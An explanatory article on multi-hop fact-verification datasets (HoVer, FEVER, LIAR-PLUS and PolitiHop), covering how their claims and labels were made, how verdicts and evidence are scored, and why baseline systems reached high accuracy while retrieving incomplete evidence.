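# Multi-hop fact verification: what HoVer, LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop test

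## What does multi-hop fact verification ask a system to do?

Multi-hop fact verification means judging a claim by combining several pieces of evidence, none of which is enough to settle the claim alone. Each step in combining the evidence is called a hop. The task is a form of automated fact-checking, which uses software to compare statements with written sources. The claim is the statement being checked, often one sentence and sometimes a short paragraph. The verdict is the label a system or person gives the claim, such as "supported", "false" or "half-true".

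One reason to automate fact-checking is the number of claims. Journalists at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, search speeches, advertisements and social media every day for statements to check. Because they cannot check everything, they publish on only the most newsworthy and significant statements (Adair, *Principles of PolitiFact*, 2013).

Researchers measure progress on datasets of claims that people have already judged. *HOVER* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) introduced the HoVer dataset, about 26,000 claims written from Wikipedia that each need evidence from two, three or four articles. *Where is Your Evidence* (Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan, 2018) released LIAR-PLUS, which pairs political claims from PolitiFact with justifications from the journalists' own articles. For PolitiHop, Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*,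 took 500 PolitiFact claims and marked by hand the sentences in each article that together justify the verdict. LIAR-PLUS does not mark the pieces of evidence that a reader must link, so it is not itself a multi-hop dataset, but Ostrowski and colleagues used it to train a multi-hop system for PolitiHop.

### From claim to verdict

One of HoVer's two-hop claims is that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier currently drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for model year 2006, in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series, an American stock-car championship. A system receives only this claim and access to English Wikipedia.

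A system must first find the right documents. The baseline system from Jiang and colleagues ranks articles by TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, then re-ranks the top twenty. The Carpentier claim needs two articles, one on the Ford Fusion and one on Carpentier. Both names appear in the claim, which makes the search fairly easy, but HoVer's longer claims replace such names with descriptions.

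Next the system has to pick the sentence in the Ford article that gives 2006 as the car's first model year and the sentence in the Carpentier article about his racing a Fusion in the Sprint Cup. The other sentences in the two articles are irrelevant, however closely they resemble the claim in subject and wording.

Then it has to combine the two sentences. The one about Carpentier establishes the driver, the car and the series, but it contains no model year, so it would fit the claim just as well if the year were 2009 instead of 2006. The year comes from the sentence about the Fusion, which doesn't say who drives the car. A reader can join the two because both mention the Ford Fusion.

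Finally, the system gives a verdict, which in HoVer is either "supported" or "not supported". This claim counts as supported, even though it contains the word "currently" and the sentence about Carpentier is in the past tense. The verdict describes how well the claim matches a fixed collection of text, not what Carpentier drives today.

In practice, one model usually combines the evidence and gives the verdict in a single step. The order of the stages still matters because each stage works only with the output of the one before it. If the search misses the Ford article, no later stage can recover the model year from the evidence, and the model that gives the verdict has to guess or rely on what it learned in training.

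### FEVER and the one-sentence claim

This sequence of stages became standard with FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) assembled its 185,445 claims in two rounds. In the first, annotators wrote short claims, each about a single fact, from sentences drawn at random from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. They also altered the claims in six ways: paraphrasing them, negating them, replacing a person, thing or relation with a similar or a dissimilar one, and making them more general or more specific. Only some of these changes reversed the truth of the claim.

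In the second round, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from gave it one of three labels: "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. Under the strict guidelines for the third, a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships, so the correct label is "not enough info".

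A single sentence is enough to check most FEVER claims. In an example from Thorne and colleagues, a sentence placing Kauai in Hawaii refutes the claim that Kauai is Fiji's largest island. Only 16.82% of the claims require combining several sentences. One of these is the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. One Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another identifies that county as the most populous.

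The rarity of such cases affected the systems people built. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition among 23 teams, which combined evidence in very different ways. The winning team, from the University of North Carolina, joined all the selected sentences into one string and classified that. A team from Columbia University had its model judge the claim against each sentence and then took a majority vote. Voting is reasonable when any one good sentence is enough, but it works poorly for the Carpentier claim, because a careful judge who saw either sentence alone would answer "not enough info".

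### PolitiFact's scale

FEVER's claims are also artificial, because people wrote them to order from an encyclopedia. PolitiFact checks statements that someone has actually made in public. The site began in 2007 at the Florida newspaper now called the *Tampa Bay Times*. It is now a nonprofit newsroom that lists its sources for every check, as Hine explained in *We want to be more transparent with you about our fact-checking* (2024). A writer researches the claim and drafts an article with a recommended rating, and a panel of at least three editors then decides the rating. Adair defines the six steps of the scale, the Truth-O-Meter, roughly as follows:

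- True: the statement is accurate and nothing significant is missing.
- Mostly True: it is accurate but needs clarification or more information.
- Half True: it is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context.
- Mostly False: it has some truth in it but leaves out critical facts that would change the impression.
- False: it is not accurate.
- Pants on Fire: it is not accurate, and it is ridiculous besides.

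The middle ratings on this scale have no counterpart in FEVER. A statement can be accurate word for word and still fall short of True because the speaker left something out. A sentence that matches the claim won't reveal the omission, so a system also needs the missing context and a way to weigh it. PolitiFact's editors also do this weighing for compound statements, looking at each part before rating the whole.

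PolitiFact called the fourth step "Barely True" until July 2011. It changed the name after readers complained that it put too much weight on "true", according to Adair's *A change in the meter* (2011). The old name remains in LIAR, a collection of 12,800 PolitiFact statements that Wang published in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017). LIAR-PLUS extends this collection. PolitiHop has only three labels: true, half-true and false.

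### Two meanings of "hop"

HoVer and PolitiHop define hops differently. In HoVer, Jiang and colleagues count supporting documents, so the Carpentier claim has two hops because its evidence lies in two Wikipedia articles. In PolitiHop, Ostrowski and colleagues count linked sentences within one PolitiFact article, where each sentence follows from the one before. If the two sentences about Carpentier and the Fusion were in the same article, the claim would have one hop by HoVer's definition and two by PolitiHop's.

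FEVER's single-hop share depends on whether you count pages or sentences. Its annotators drew on more than one page for 12.15% of claims, so about 88% are single-hop in HoVer's sense. The share is 83.2% when counted by sentences, as already noted. In PolitiHop, only 24.8% of claims need just one sentence.

An extra hop in HoVer means finding another article among the millions in Wikipedia, while an extra hop in PolitiHop means choosing another sentence from an article the system already has. Those articles average 28 sentences. Scores on "three-hop" claims from the two datasets therefore measure different skills and can't be compared directly.

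### How the scores work

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of claims that receive the right verdict. Accuracy overstates how good a system is when one label dominates. About three quarters of the claims in PolitiHop's test set are false, and Ostrowski and colleagues report that always answering "false" gives 75.0% accuracy. The score from always giving the most common label is called the majority baseline.

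Macro-F1 corrects for this. It starts from two quantities, worked out for each label separately. Precision for "false" is the share of the system's "false" verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of the truly false claims that the system labels "false". F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The program that always answers "false" has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1 on that label, which gives an F1 of 0.857. Its F1 is 0 on "true" and "half-true" because it never gives those answers. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the three labels, which is 0.286, or 28.6 on the usual 100-point scale. Rare labels count as much as common ones in this average, so the program scores low despite its 75% accuracy.

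Precision, recall and F1 also apply to evidence. A sentence rationale is a sentence labelled in the dataset as needed for the verdict. Precision is the share of returned sentences that are rationales, and recall is the share of rationales that the system returned. The FEVER competition used a stricter version of recall, giving credit for a claim only if the system returned every sentence in at least one group of sentences sufficient for the verdict. Teams traded precision against recall. In the results Thorne and colleagues published, the team Papelo had 92.18% precision and 50.02% recall, while a team from University College London had 22.16% precision and 82.84% recall.

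Researchers also use a joint score, the share of claims for which a system both gives the right verdict and retrieves sufficient evidence, because none of these figures shows whether it did both on the same claim. The Rodney King claim, for example, has two rationales, one on the page about the riots and one on the page about Los Angeles County. Suppose a system returns three sentences from the riots page, only one of them a rationale, and gives the verdict "supported".

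| Measure | Calculation | Result for this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the verdict is right | 1 |
| Evidence precision | 1 rationale among 3 returned sentences | 0.33 |
| Evidence recall | 1 of 2 rationales returned | 0.50 |
| Evidence F1 | 2 × 0.33 × 0.50 / (0.33 + 0.50) | 0.40 |
| Joint score | the evidence is incomplete | 0 |

The system may have guessed, or its model may have learned the population ranking of American counties during training. Either way, a reader could not confirm the claim from the three sentences. If the system had also returned the sentence about the county, the joint score would have been 1, despite the two useless sentences.

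The joint score comes in two versions. The FEVER score, which Ostrowski and colleagues also use for PolitiHop, requires the right verdict and every sentence of at least one sufficient group. Claims labelled "not enough info" are exempt from the evidence requirement because they have no evidence to find. Since the three labels are equally common in the FEVER test set, a program that always answers "not enough info" scores 33.33%. The HoVer score requires the right verdict and at least one rationale from every supporting document. It is more lenient when a document contains two needed sentences, because finding one of them is enough, but it requires evidence for every label.

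The winner of the FEVER competition had an accuracy of 68.21% and a FEVER score of 64.21%. The gap between the two kinds of measure was much larger on HoVer. One version of the baseline that Jiang and colleagues tested on the development set, a portion of the data kept aside for tuning, gave the right verdict for 73.7% of claims but had a HoVer score of 14.5%. People who attempted a sample of 100 claims reached 88% and 81%. The exemption for "not enough info" narrows the gap on FEVER somewhat, so the two contests are not strictly comparable. For about four in five of the HoVer claims that the baseline judged correctly, it had not retrieved evidence from every document that the verdict depends on. Random guessing would have given the right verdict half the time, because the development set has only two labels and they are equally common.

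## How does HoVer make claims that need up to four documents?

Jiang and colleagues made HoVer's claims in three stages from about 12,000 question-and-answer pairs in *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 112,779 such pairs about Wikipedia articles. First, crowdworkers rewrote the pairs as statements and lengthened some of these with descriptions from other articles. People and software then altered many of the claims so that the evidence might no longer support them. Finally, workers compared the claims with their evidence and labelled them.

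### Rewriting questions as two-hop claims

To collect HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues looked for pairs of Wikipedia articles in which the first paragraph of one links to the other. They showed both opening paragraphs to a crowdworker, who wrote a question that draws on both. One example question is when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader has to work out that this is Thom Yorke and then look up his date of birth. Other questions compare two similar things, for example Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant by the number of basketball teams they played for. The workers also marked the sentences that support the answer, and these became HoVer's first rationales.

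For HoVer, a worker merged each question with its answer into a claim. One question asked in what city the band behind the album *Telos* had formed, and the answer was Indianapolis. The resulting claim was "Telos was an album by a band formed in Indianapolis". Workers could not add or omit information. Three other workers then checked each claim, and Jiang and colleagues kept it if at least two found it valid and true to the original question and answer. They labelled the claims they kept "supported" without a further check.

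Claims made this way have two supporting documents, but a reader may not need both. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) examined 100 HotpotQA questions of the Radiohead type and found that only 27% required multi-hop reasoning. For another 35%, a reader could get the answer from one paragraph because the decoy paragraphs supplied with the question were weak, often leaving only one candidate answer of the right type. Yang and colleagues had reported that 92% of their development questions were multi-hop. The figures probably differ because a question written from two paragraphs can still be answerable from one.

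Jiang and colleagues added hops to try to give each claim at least one supporting document that a search on the claim's own words would rarely find.

### Replacing names with descriptions

To add a third document, a worker replaces a name in the claim with a short description of the person or thing it refers to. The worker receives up to five Wikipedia articles that link to that person or thing, picks one, and takes the description from one of its sentences.

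In the Ford Fusion claim, HoVer replaces "Patrick Carpentier" with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". The article on that season of CART, an American racing series, records that Carpentier won this award for best newcomer. The claim now has three supporting documents, including Carpentier's own article, whose title no longer appears in the claim.

There are two methods for choosing which name to remove. Method 1 removes the title of one of the supporting documents, as in the Carpentier case. Jiang and colleagues excluded new articles whose titles appear in the text of the claim's other documents, which makes the new article harder to reach from them. Method 2 removes a name that is linked in the text of a supporting document but is not the title of any, such as NASCAR, which Carpentier's article mentions. All three-hop claims come from Method 1. Workers made four-hop claims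 by applying either method to a three-hop claim.

The table shows how the Fusion claim grew. Each four-hop version starts from the three-hop claim.

| Hops | Name removed | Description in its place | Supporting documents the claim no longer names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none | none |
| 3 | Patrick Carpentier | the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season | Carpentier |
| 4 (Method 1) | Ford Fusion | the model of car Trevor Bayne drives | Carpentier, Ford Fusion |
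| 4 (Method 1) | 1997 CART season | a CART season whose last round was the 1997 Marlboro 500 | Carpentier, 1997 CART season |
| 4 (Method 2) | NASCAR | the group that held an event at the Saugus Speedway | Carpentier |

Jiang and colleagues draw each claim as a graph, with a point for each document and a line for each hyperlink or comparison between two documents. The two-hop claim's graph is a single line between the Fusion and Carpentier. The three-hop claim's graph is a chain with Carpentier in the middle. A fourth document can extend the chain at the Fusion end, as Trevor Bayne's article does, or at the other end, as the article on the Marlboro 500 does. It can also attach to Carpentier, forming a star. Only Method 2 can make the star, because the three-hop claim no longer contains Carpentier's name for Method 1 to replace.

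The last column of the table shows that claims with the same number of hops can differ a good deal in difficulty. The star-shaped claim still names three of its four documents, so a search on its words could find those directly. In the Marlboro 500 version, a system has to use the race to find the season, and then use the season to find Carpentier.

*Baleen* (Khattab, Potts and Zaharia, 2021) describes another HoVer claim that a system has to work through in order. The claim is that the most valuable player of a game Red Flaherty umpired was elected to the Baseball Hall of Fame. Flaherty's article lists the World Series of 1955, 1958, 1965 and 1970. The article on the 1965 series gives Sandy Koufax as its most valuable player, and Koufax's article records his election. A search can go wrong by confusing Red Flaherty with Robert Flaherty, by going straight to the Hall of Fame, or by following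 the 1958 series instead of the 1965 one. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026), which uses HoVer to test a retrieval system, calls such chains fragile because missing one step leads to failure.

The added descriptions also lengthen the claims, from an average of 19.0 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) for two hops to 31.6 for four, compared with 9.4 in FEVER. To keep the longer claims readable, workers could split them into several sentences linked by pronouns. Jiang and colleagues compare these claims to the logic puzzles in aptitude tests. The comparison is fair, since hardly anyone would identify a racing driver by the last race of the season in which he was the best newcomer. The four-hop claims test whether a system can connect facts across Wikipedia articles, but few statements that circulate in public resemble them.

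### Altering the claims

In the second stage, workers made some claims more specific and others more general. One claim about a group of Danish painters mentions the artist that Ossian Elgström studied with in 1907. A worker made it more specific by changing "artist" to "muralist", and more general by changing "1907" to "the early 1900s". A more general claim follows from the original, so it should be supported if the original was, but a more specific claim adds a detail that the evidence may not cover.

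Workers had to keep the titles of supporting documents unchanged so that the altered claim would need the same evidence. They also could not change locations, because replacing Manhattan with New York, for example, would require the further fact that Manhattan is in New York.

Two other methods relied on software. In entity substitution, a program replaced a name with another of the same type from the eight decoy paragraphs that Yang and colleagues had retrieved for the original question. This turned the American director of the film *Shanghai Noon* into a Danish one. It could produce nonsense, such as a claim that listed the *New York Times* among a director's film credits. In word substitution, a large version of BERT generated replacements for ordinary words, because people tended to reuse the same few words. It changed "songs" to "tracks" and "songwriter" to "producer" in a claim about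 a Swedish musician. Only 500 of the claims BERT altered passed the later checks.

Workers also negated claims by adding or removing a word such as "not", or by using an opposite, such as "imaginary creature" for "true creature". Earlier research had found that most claims with a negation word are refuted, which lets a model guess the verdict from that word. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept only some of the negated two-hop claims, and 60% of those contain no explicit negation.

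A very small edit can change a claim's label. One three-hop claim describes *Shanghai Noon* as the film that Roger Yuan appeared in and the first by an American director whose other credits include *Showtime*, *Failure to Launch* and *Marmaduke*. Yuan's article confirms that he appeared in the film. The film's article identifies it as the first that Tom Dey directed, and Dey's article gives his nationality and other credits, so the claim is supported.

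A worker then changed "appeared in" to "starred in", and the claim became "not supported". Someone can appear in a film without starring in it, and none of the three articles gives Yuan a starring role. The article on the film lists Jackie Chan, Owen Wilson and Lucy Liu as its stars. Both versions of the claim have the same names and the same links between documents, so a system that only measures how much the claim and the evidence overlap would probably give both the same verdict.

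The labels are not always so strict. In a four-hop claim from the same family, Yuan "starred in" a Vietnamese film and in an American director's debut. That debut is again *Shanghai Noon*, yet Jiang and colleagues list the claim as supported.

### Why HoVer has only two labels

In the third stage, workers labelled all the three- and four-hop claims and all the altered two-hop claims. They had to judge each claim using only the supporting sentences, common sense and their knowledge of English. For example, they could treat "captain" and "leader" as synonyms, or assume that a person has only one place of birth.

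At this point HoVer still used FEVER's three labels, and five workers labelled each claim. Jiang and colleagues kept a claim if at least three of them agreed and discarded 2,222 claims on which the votes split two, two and one.

They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

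A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. HoVer's was 0.63, a little below the 0.68 that Thorne and colleagues reported for FEVER's shorter claims. A second check gave more cause for concern. When another annotator labelled a sample of 100 claims, only 63% of the new labels matched the majority's. (It is a coincidence that the two figures look alike.)

Most of the disagreement was about whether a claim was refuted or merely lacked evidence. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the claim "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director". The evidence is a statement that the English director Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* in 2010. "English" seems to contradict "American", but Bale could have made another film that year with an American, so the correct label is "not enough info". Bale did in fact make one, *The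 Fighter*, directed by David O. Russell. (*The Dark Knight* actually came out in 2008, so the date in the example is wrong.)

HoVer lengthens claims by replacing names with descriptions, which probably makes this problem more common. A name usually refers to one person or film, but a description such as "a 2010 movie" may fit several, and evidence against one of them does not refute the claim.

The ban on outside knowledge also makes some claims hard to classify. One claim places Middlebury College and Northwestern University in Pennsylvania, while their articles place them in Vermont and Illinois. Jiang and colleagues count even this claim as ambiguous, because refuting it takes some knowledge of American geography.

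They had written a long list of rules for such cases, but the rules did not produce consistent labels, so they merged "refuted" and "not enough info" into "not supported". With two labels, agreement in the sample of 100 rose from 63% to 90%. They justified the merger by pointing out that HoVer is mainly a test of retrieval.

After the merger, the label no longer shows whether the evidence contradicts a claim or leaves it open. The Bale claim, which is true, has the same label as a claim that the evidence disproves. This matters to someone checking misinformation, who would correct a disproved claim but do more research on an open one.

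Professional fact-checkers blur this distinction too. In *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of claims from fact-checking sites, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023) note that many fact-checking organisations mark a claim as refuted when they find nothing to support it. They told their own annotators to use "not enough evidence" in such cases, whatever the original rating.

Another way to keep the labels apart is to set them when writing the claims. The annotators for *EX-FEVER* (2023), a later multi-hop dataset, first wrote a supported claim, then changed it to make a refuted claim and a claim with too little evidence. This avoids the disagreement over labels, but it can make the task too easy. For two-hop claims with too little evidence, the annotators wrote something unrelated to the documents, so a model can recognise these claims from the change of topic.

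Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, show that such training can carry over badly to harder cases. They trained a language model to check scientific claims, using a fixed placeholder as the evidence for every "not enough info" example. The model scored perfectly on new examples with placeholders. But when they tested it on 54 claims whose evidence human annotators had confirmed was on topic but insufficient, it did not recognise the evidence as insufficient for any of them. On average, it gave a 1.3% probability that the evidence was insufficient. HoVer's two labels can't distinguish a system with this weakness from one that recognises missing evidence but overlooks contradictions.

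Some doubtful labels remain after the merger. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 HoVer claims as part of a larger study. Language models flagged suspicious labels, and people then inspected them and judged 19 of the 300 claims ambiguous. The true share could be higher, because the researchers had already filtered out vague statements and did not inspect the claims the models had not flagged.

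### The size of the dataset

The finished dataset has 26,171 claims, of which 15,023 are supported and 11,148 are not.

| Part | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9,052 | 6,084 | 3,035 | 18,171 |
| Development | 1,126 | 1,835 | 1,039 | 4,000 |
| Test | not listed | not listed | not listed | 4,000 |

Half of the training claims have two hops, but nearly three quarters of the development claims have three or four, so systems are trained on easier claims than they are evaluated on. The development and test sets each contain equal numbers of the two labels, while in the training set the share of supported claims falls as the number of hops rises.

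Cost limited the size of the HoVer dataset. Workers received an average of 12 cents per task and up to 40 cents for adding a hop, which meant reading another article and rewriting the claim. Jiang and colleagues used only a small part of HotpotQA because longer claims take more time to judge and make quality harder to control.

### How the 2020 baseline lost the evidence

After the TF-IDF search, the baseline uses three BERT models in turn. The first keeps at most five of the top twenty articles, the second selects sentences from these, and the third gives the verdict. Jiang and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately. In one test, they gave the third model gold evidence (the evidence marked correct in the dataset) so that its verdict did not depend on the search. The table shows development set results in percent. The retrieval figures cover only supported claims, and the human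 figures come from a sample of 100 claims.

| Measure | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents among TF-IDF's top 5 | 42.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 16.5 |
| All documents among TF-IDF's top 100 | 80.0 | 39.2 | 15.6 | 44.6 |
| BERT's accuracy with gold evidence | 79.8 | 83.5 | 78.6 | 81.2 |
| Human accuracy with gold evidence | 92.6 | 88.4 | 87.2 | 90.0 |

The extra hops made evidence much harder to find. Even a list of a hundred articles included all the necessary ones for only about 16% of four-hop claims, because the titles of some necessary articles no longer match the words of the claim. Once BERT had the evidence, its accuracy was about the same for four-hop claims as for two-hop claims.

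The baseline's TF-IDF search missed some of the evidence for at least two thirds of supported claims, so no later model could recover all of it for those claims. The top ten articles included every one needed for 23.1% of supported claims, and the top twenty-five did for 31.8%. The baseline passes twenty articles to the next step, so the share for those twenty must lie in between.

Retrieval has improved since. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) reports that a current system's top five results include all the needed documents for 68.3% of the same 2,000 supported claims, compared with 16.5% for TF-IDF. The comparison is fair only if both systems searched all of Wikipedia. Some recent tests use a much smaller collection, which makes the search easier.

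### How accuracy stayed high without the evidence

The HoVer score requires the right verdict and a rationale from every supporting document. Under the rules on the project's website, *What is HoVer?* by UNC Chapel Hill and Verisk Analytics, only the first k + 1 documents count for a claim with k hops, and only the two top-ranked sentences from each. A four-hop claim therefore allows five documents and ten sentences, so a system cannot raise its score by returning hundreds of sentences. The baseline scored 15.3% on the test set. By May 2021, Khattab and colleagues' system had reached 57.5%.

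HoVer requires a sentence from every document whichever label is correct, which can be more evidence than a claim logically needs. *FEVEROUS* (Aly et al., 2021), another dataset based on Wikipedia, accepts evidence that disproves any one part of a refuted claim. In the claim that lists the *New York Times* among a director's credits, the error has nothing to do with Yuan's Vietnamese film, but HoVer still gives a system no credit unless it finds a sentence about that film. Cases like this may explain part of the gap between accuracy and the HoVer score.

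Most of it must have another cause, as a rough calculation shows. The version of the baseline with 73.7% accuracy had a HoVer score of 14.5%. Suppose that, when it had found all the evidence, it judged as well as BERT did with gold evidence, which was 81.2% of the time. It would then have found all the evidence for about 18% of claims:

14.5 / 0.812 ≈ 18

Now imagine a strict reader who receives the same retrieved sentences. This reader answers "supported" only when the evidence is complete and "not supported" in every other case. The reader is right about all the claims that are not supported, which make up half of the development set. If the evidence is equally complete for both labels, the reader is also right about 18% of the supported half:

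50 + 0.18 × 50 = 59

The baseline judged 73.7% of claims correctly, almost 15 percentage points more. For at least that extra share of claims, it must have correctly answered "supported" even though the evidence was incomplete.

The merged label explains much of the strict reader's 59%. "Not supported" is the right answer for half of the claims, and a system gets the same credit whether it found a contradiction or found nothing. The rest probably comes from partial evidence and the wording of the claims. A system that finds two of three documents may happen to find the one that shows a detail was altered. BERT reached 63.7% with no evidence, so the claims contain some clues to their labels.

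Jiang and colleagues trained the model that gives the verdict in two ways. When it was trained on gold evidence and then given retrieved evidence, its accuracy was 67.6% and its HoVer score 14.9%. The version trained on retrieved evidence, used in the calculation above, was more accurate but had a slightly lower HoVer score. Training on incomplete evidence may have taught the model to guess better. The extra correct verdicts did not come with complete evidence, because the HoVer score would then have risen too.

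People showed no such gap, and found a rationale in every document for nearly all the claims they judged correctly. They had unlimited time, a program that fetched articles by title, and permission to search Wikipedia. Their HoVer score was 81%, compared with 15% for the baseline. With a sample of 100 claims, the margin of error on their score is about eight points, which is small compared with that difference. But the sentences they chose exactly matched the original annotators' selection for 56% of all claims, and for only 42% of four-hop claims.

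## What evidence do LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop take from fact-checkers' articles?

A PolitiFact journalist has already found and written up the evidence for each claim in LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop, so a system doesn't have to do the search that HoVer's baseline failed at. LIAR-PLUS gives the system the short summary at the end of the journalist's article. PolitiHop gives it the rest of the article, from which it has to pick out the sentences that justify the verdict.

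### The statements in LIAR

LIAR-PLUS takes its claims from LIAR, the dataset introduced in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*. Wang downloaded LIAR's 12,836 short statements from PolitiFact, most of them made between 2007 and 2016 in debates, interviews, advertisements, press releases and social media posts. Republicans made 5,687 of them and Democrats 4,150. Another 2,185, such as anonymous Facebook posts, have no party attached.

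The six labels are fairly balanced, with 1,050 Pants on Fire statements and between 2,063 and 2,638 for each of the other ratings. A few labels record whether a politician has changed position, which PolitiFact also rates. Wang merged "full flop", "half flip" and "no flip" into false, half-true and true, so a statement can be labelled false because the politician changed position, even if nothing they said was untrue.

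To check the ratings, Wang read a random sample of the articles and recorded whether the journalists' analysis seemed right. The agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82. This high figure shows only that the articles persuade a reader who has already seen the rating. Someone who researched the claims independently might agree less often.

LIAR also records each speaker's job, home state, party and past ratings. Mitt Romney's record, for example, has 19 statements rated Pants on Fire and 58 rated Half True. These counts include the statement being tested, so Wang warns users to subtract it first. Otherwise, the counts would reveal the rating when PolitiFact has checked a speaker only once.

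Without any evidence, a claim's wording poorly predicted its rating. Always choosing the most common label was right for 20.8% of the test claims, and the best model that used only the text was right for 27.0%. Adding all the speaker information raised this to 27.4%, about five more claims out of 1,283.

### How LIAR-PLUS extracts a justification

Most PolitiFact articles end with a summary under the heading "Our ruling" or "Summing up". Alhindi and colleagues wrote a program that copies this summary, or the last five sentences of the article if it has no such heading. The program then deletes any sentence that contains the verdict or related words and keeps the rest as the justification.

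In one claim, a Florida Democratic Party television advertisement accused Rick Scott, then the state's governor, of cutting education to pay for tax breaks for "big, powerful, well-connected corporations". According to the justification, the advertisement exaggerates, because many other kinds of business also benefited, and the link between the education cuts and the tax breaks is unclear. PolitiFact rated the claim Half True.

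Because the method is simple, it can fail in several ways. Alhindi and colleagues acknowledge that a justification can repeat the claim or miss part of the evidence, and that the last five sentences of an article are often a poor substitute for a proper summary. Some of the justifications they print begin in the middle of a sentence. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a worse case, for Marco Rubio's claim that more than half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The justification contains only a question about how Rubio did on these numbers and a repetition of the claim, with no evidence.

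The filter for verdict words was also incomplete. Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018) explain in the notes to the data that they lengthened the list of forbidden words after publishing their paper. The version of LIAR-PLUS now available for download uses the longer list, so new results on it are not directly comparable with the scores in the paper, which come from the first version.

### What the justification adds

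Alhindi and colleagues trained several models with four kinds of input: the claim alone, the claim with metadata, the claim with its justification, and all three together. The metadata included the speaker's past ratings and measures of the emotion in the claim's wording. The models had to choose among the six PolitiFact ratings or, in an easier version, between "true" (Half True and above) and "false" (Mostly False and below).

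The table shows F1 on the test set. Logistic regression gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The other columns show the better score from two neural networks that process the words in order.

| Input | Six ratings, logistic regression | Six ratings, neural network | Two groups, logistic regression | Two groups, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
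| Claim and metadata | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Claim and justification | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| All three | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The justification helped every model, and the metadata made little difference. For logistic regression with six ratings, the largest gain was on Pants on Fire, where F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.38. Half True rose from 0.24 to 0.41, but False only from 0.31 to 0.35. (These averages give more weight to common labels, unlike macro-F1, but with labels this balanced the difference is small.)

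It is less clear how the justification helped. One claim was that Donald Trump had given more money to Democratic candidates than to Republicans. According to the justification, Trump had given about $350,000 more to Republicans, though only because of recent donations. Logistic regression gave the right rating, Mostly False, only when it had the justification. Alhindi and colleagues suggest that the model benefited from the contrast between "more to Republicans" and "more to Democratic candidates", and from words such as "but".

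The contrast can't be the reason, because this model adds up separate weights for single words and can't compare a phrase in the claim with a phrase in the justification. It can only learn that certain words in a justification tend to go with certain ratings, and this justification ends with a near copy of PolitiFact's definition of Mostly False. The 12-point gain therefore shows that the journalists' summaries contain clues to the rating, not that the model checked the claim against them.

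One example of what this method misses is the claim that Canada had created more new jobs than the United States in January, which PolitiFact rated True. Most of the justification is about other months, in which the United States created far more jobs (93,000 against 15,200 in November, for example). Only the last sentence is about January, when Canada created more. Logistic regression got this claim wrong with all four kinds of input. On about half of the claims in the validation set, which the researchers used for tuning, every model was wrong.

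### The summary and the rest of the article

To test how well a model could predict ratings without the summaries, Atanasova and colleagues removed them from the PolitiFact articles in LIAR-PLUS. This left an average of 39 sentences per article, compared with four in a justification. They then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict the six ratings from the remaining text.

DistilBERT had a macro-F1 of 0.443 on the test set when given the justification, but only 0.313 when given the rest of the article. The rest of the article normally contains the facts that the justification draws on, so missing information is probably not the main reason for the drop. In the justification, the journalist has already chosen the important facts and weighed them against each other, while a model given the rest of the article has to do this itself.

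Atanasova and colleagues also wanted a system to produce its own explanations. For each training article, a program found the four sentences that shared the most word pairs with the journalist's justification. DistilBERT then learned to pick such sentences, so its explanations are extracts from the article. Training one model to pick sentences and predict ratings together raised macro-F1 on the ratings slightly, to 0.323.

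People found even the journalists' justifications hard to use. In a small test, pairs of annotators read an explanation and judged the claim true or false, or said they couldn't tell. Both annotators were correct for 40% of the journalists' justifications, 30% of the extracts from the joint model, and 24% of the extracts from a model trained only to imitate the justifications. The two annotators disagreed on 47% of the journalists' justifications, and they struggled to tell the six ratings apart. Some of models' errors on LIAR-PLUS may therefore come from justifications from which people can't determine the rating either.

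### How annotators marked the evidence in PolitiHop

For PolitiHop, people chose the evidence by hand. Ostrowski and colleagues had annotators work through 500 articles in four steps:

1. They read the claim and the article.
2. They picked sentences that together give enough evidence to verify the claim, each following from the one before.
3. They gave the claim a verdict.
4. They opened the relevant links in the article and checked whether the original sources contained the same evidence.

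The last step could have shown whether a system could work without PolitiFact's article, but it produced too little data for a reliable answer. The annotators used the articles without the closing summaries, according to the data notes by Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020). The files contain both PolitiFact's rating and the annotators' verdict.

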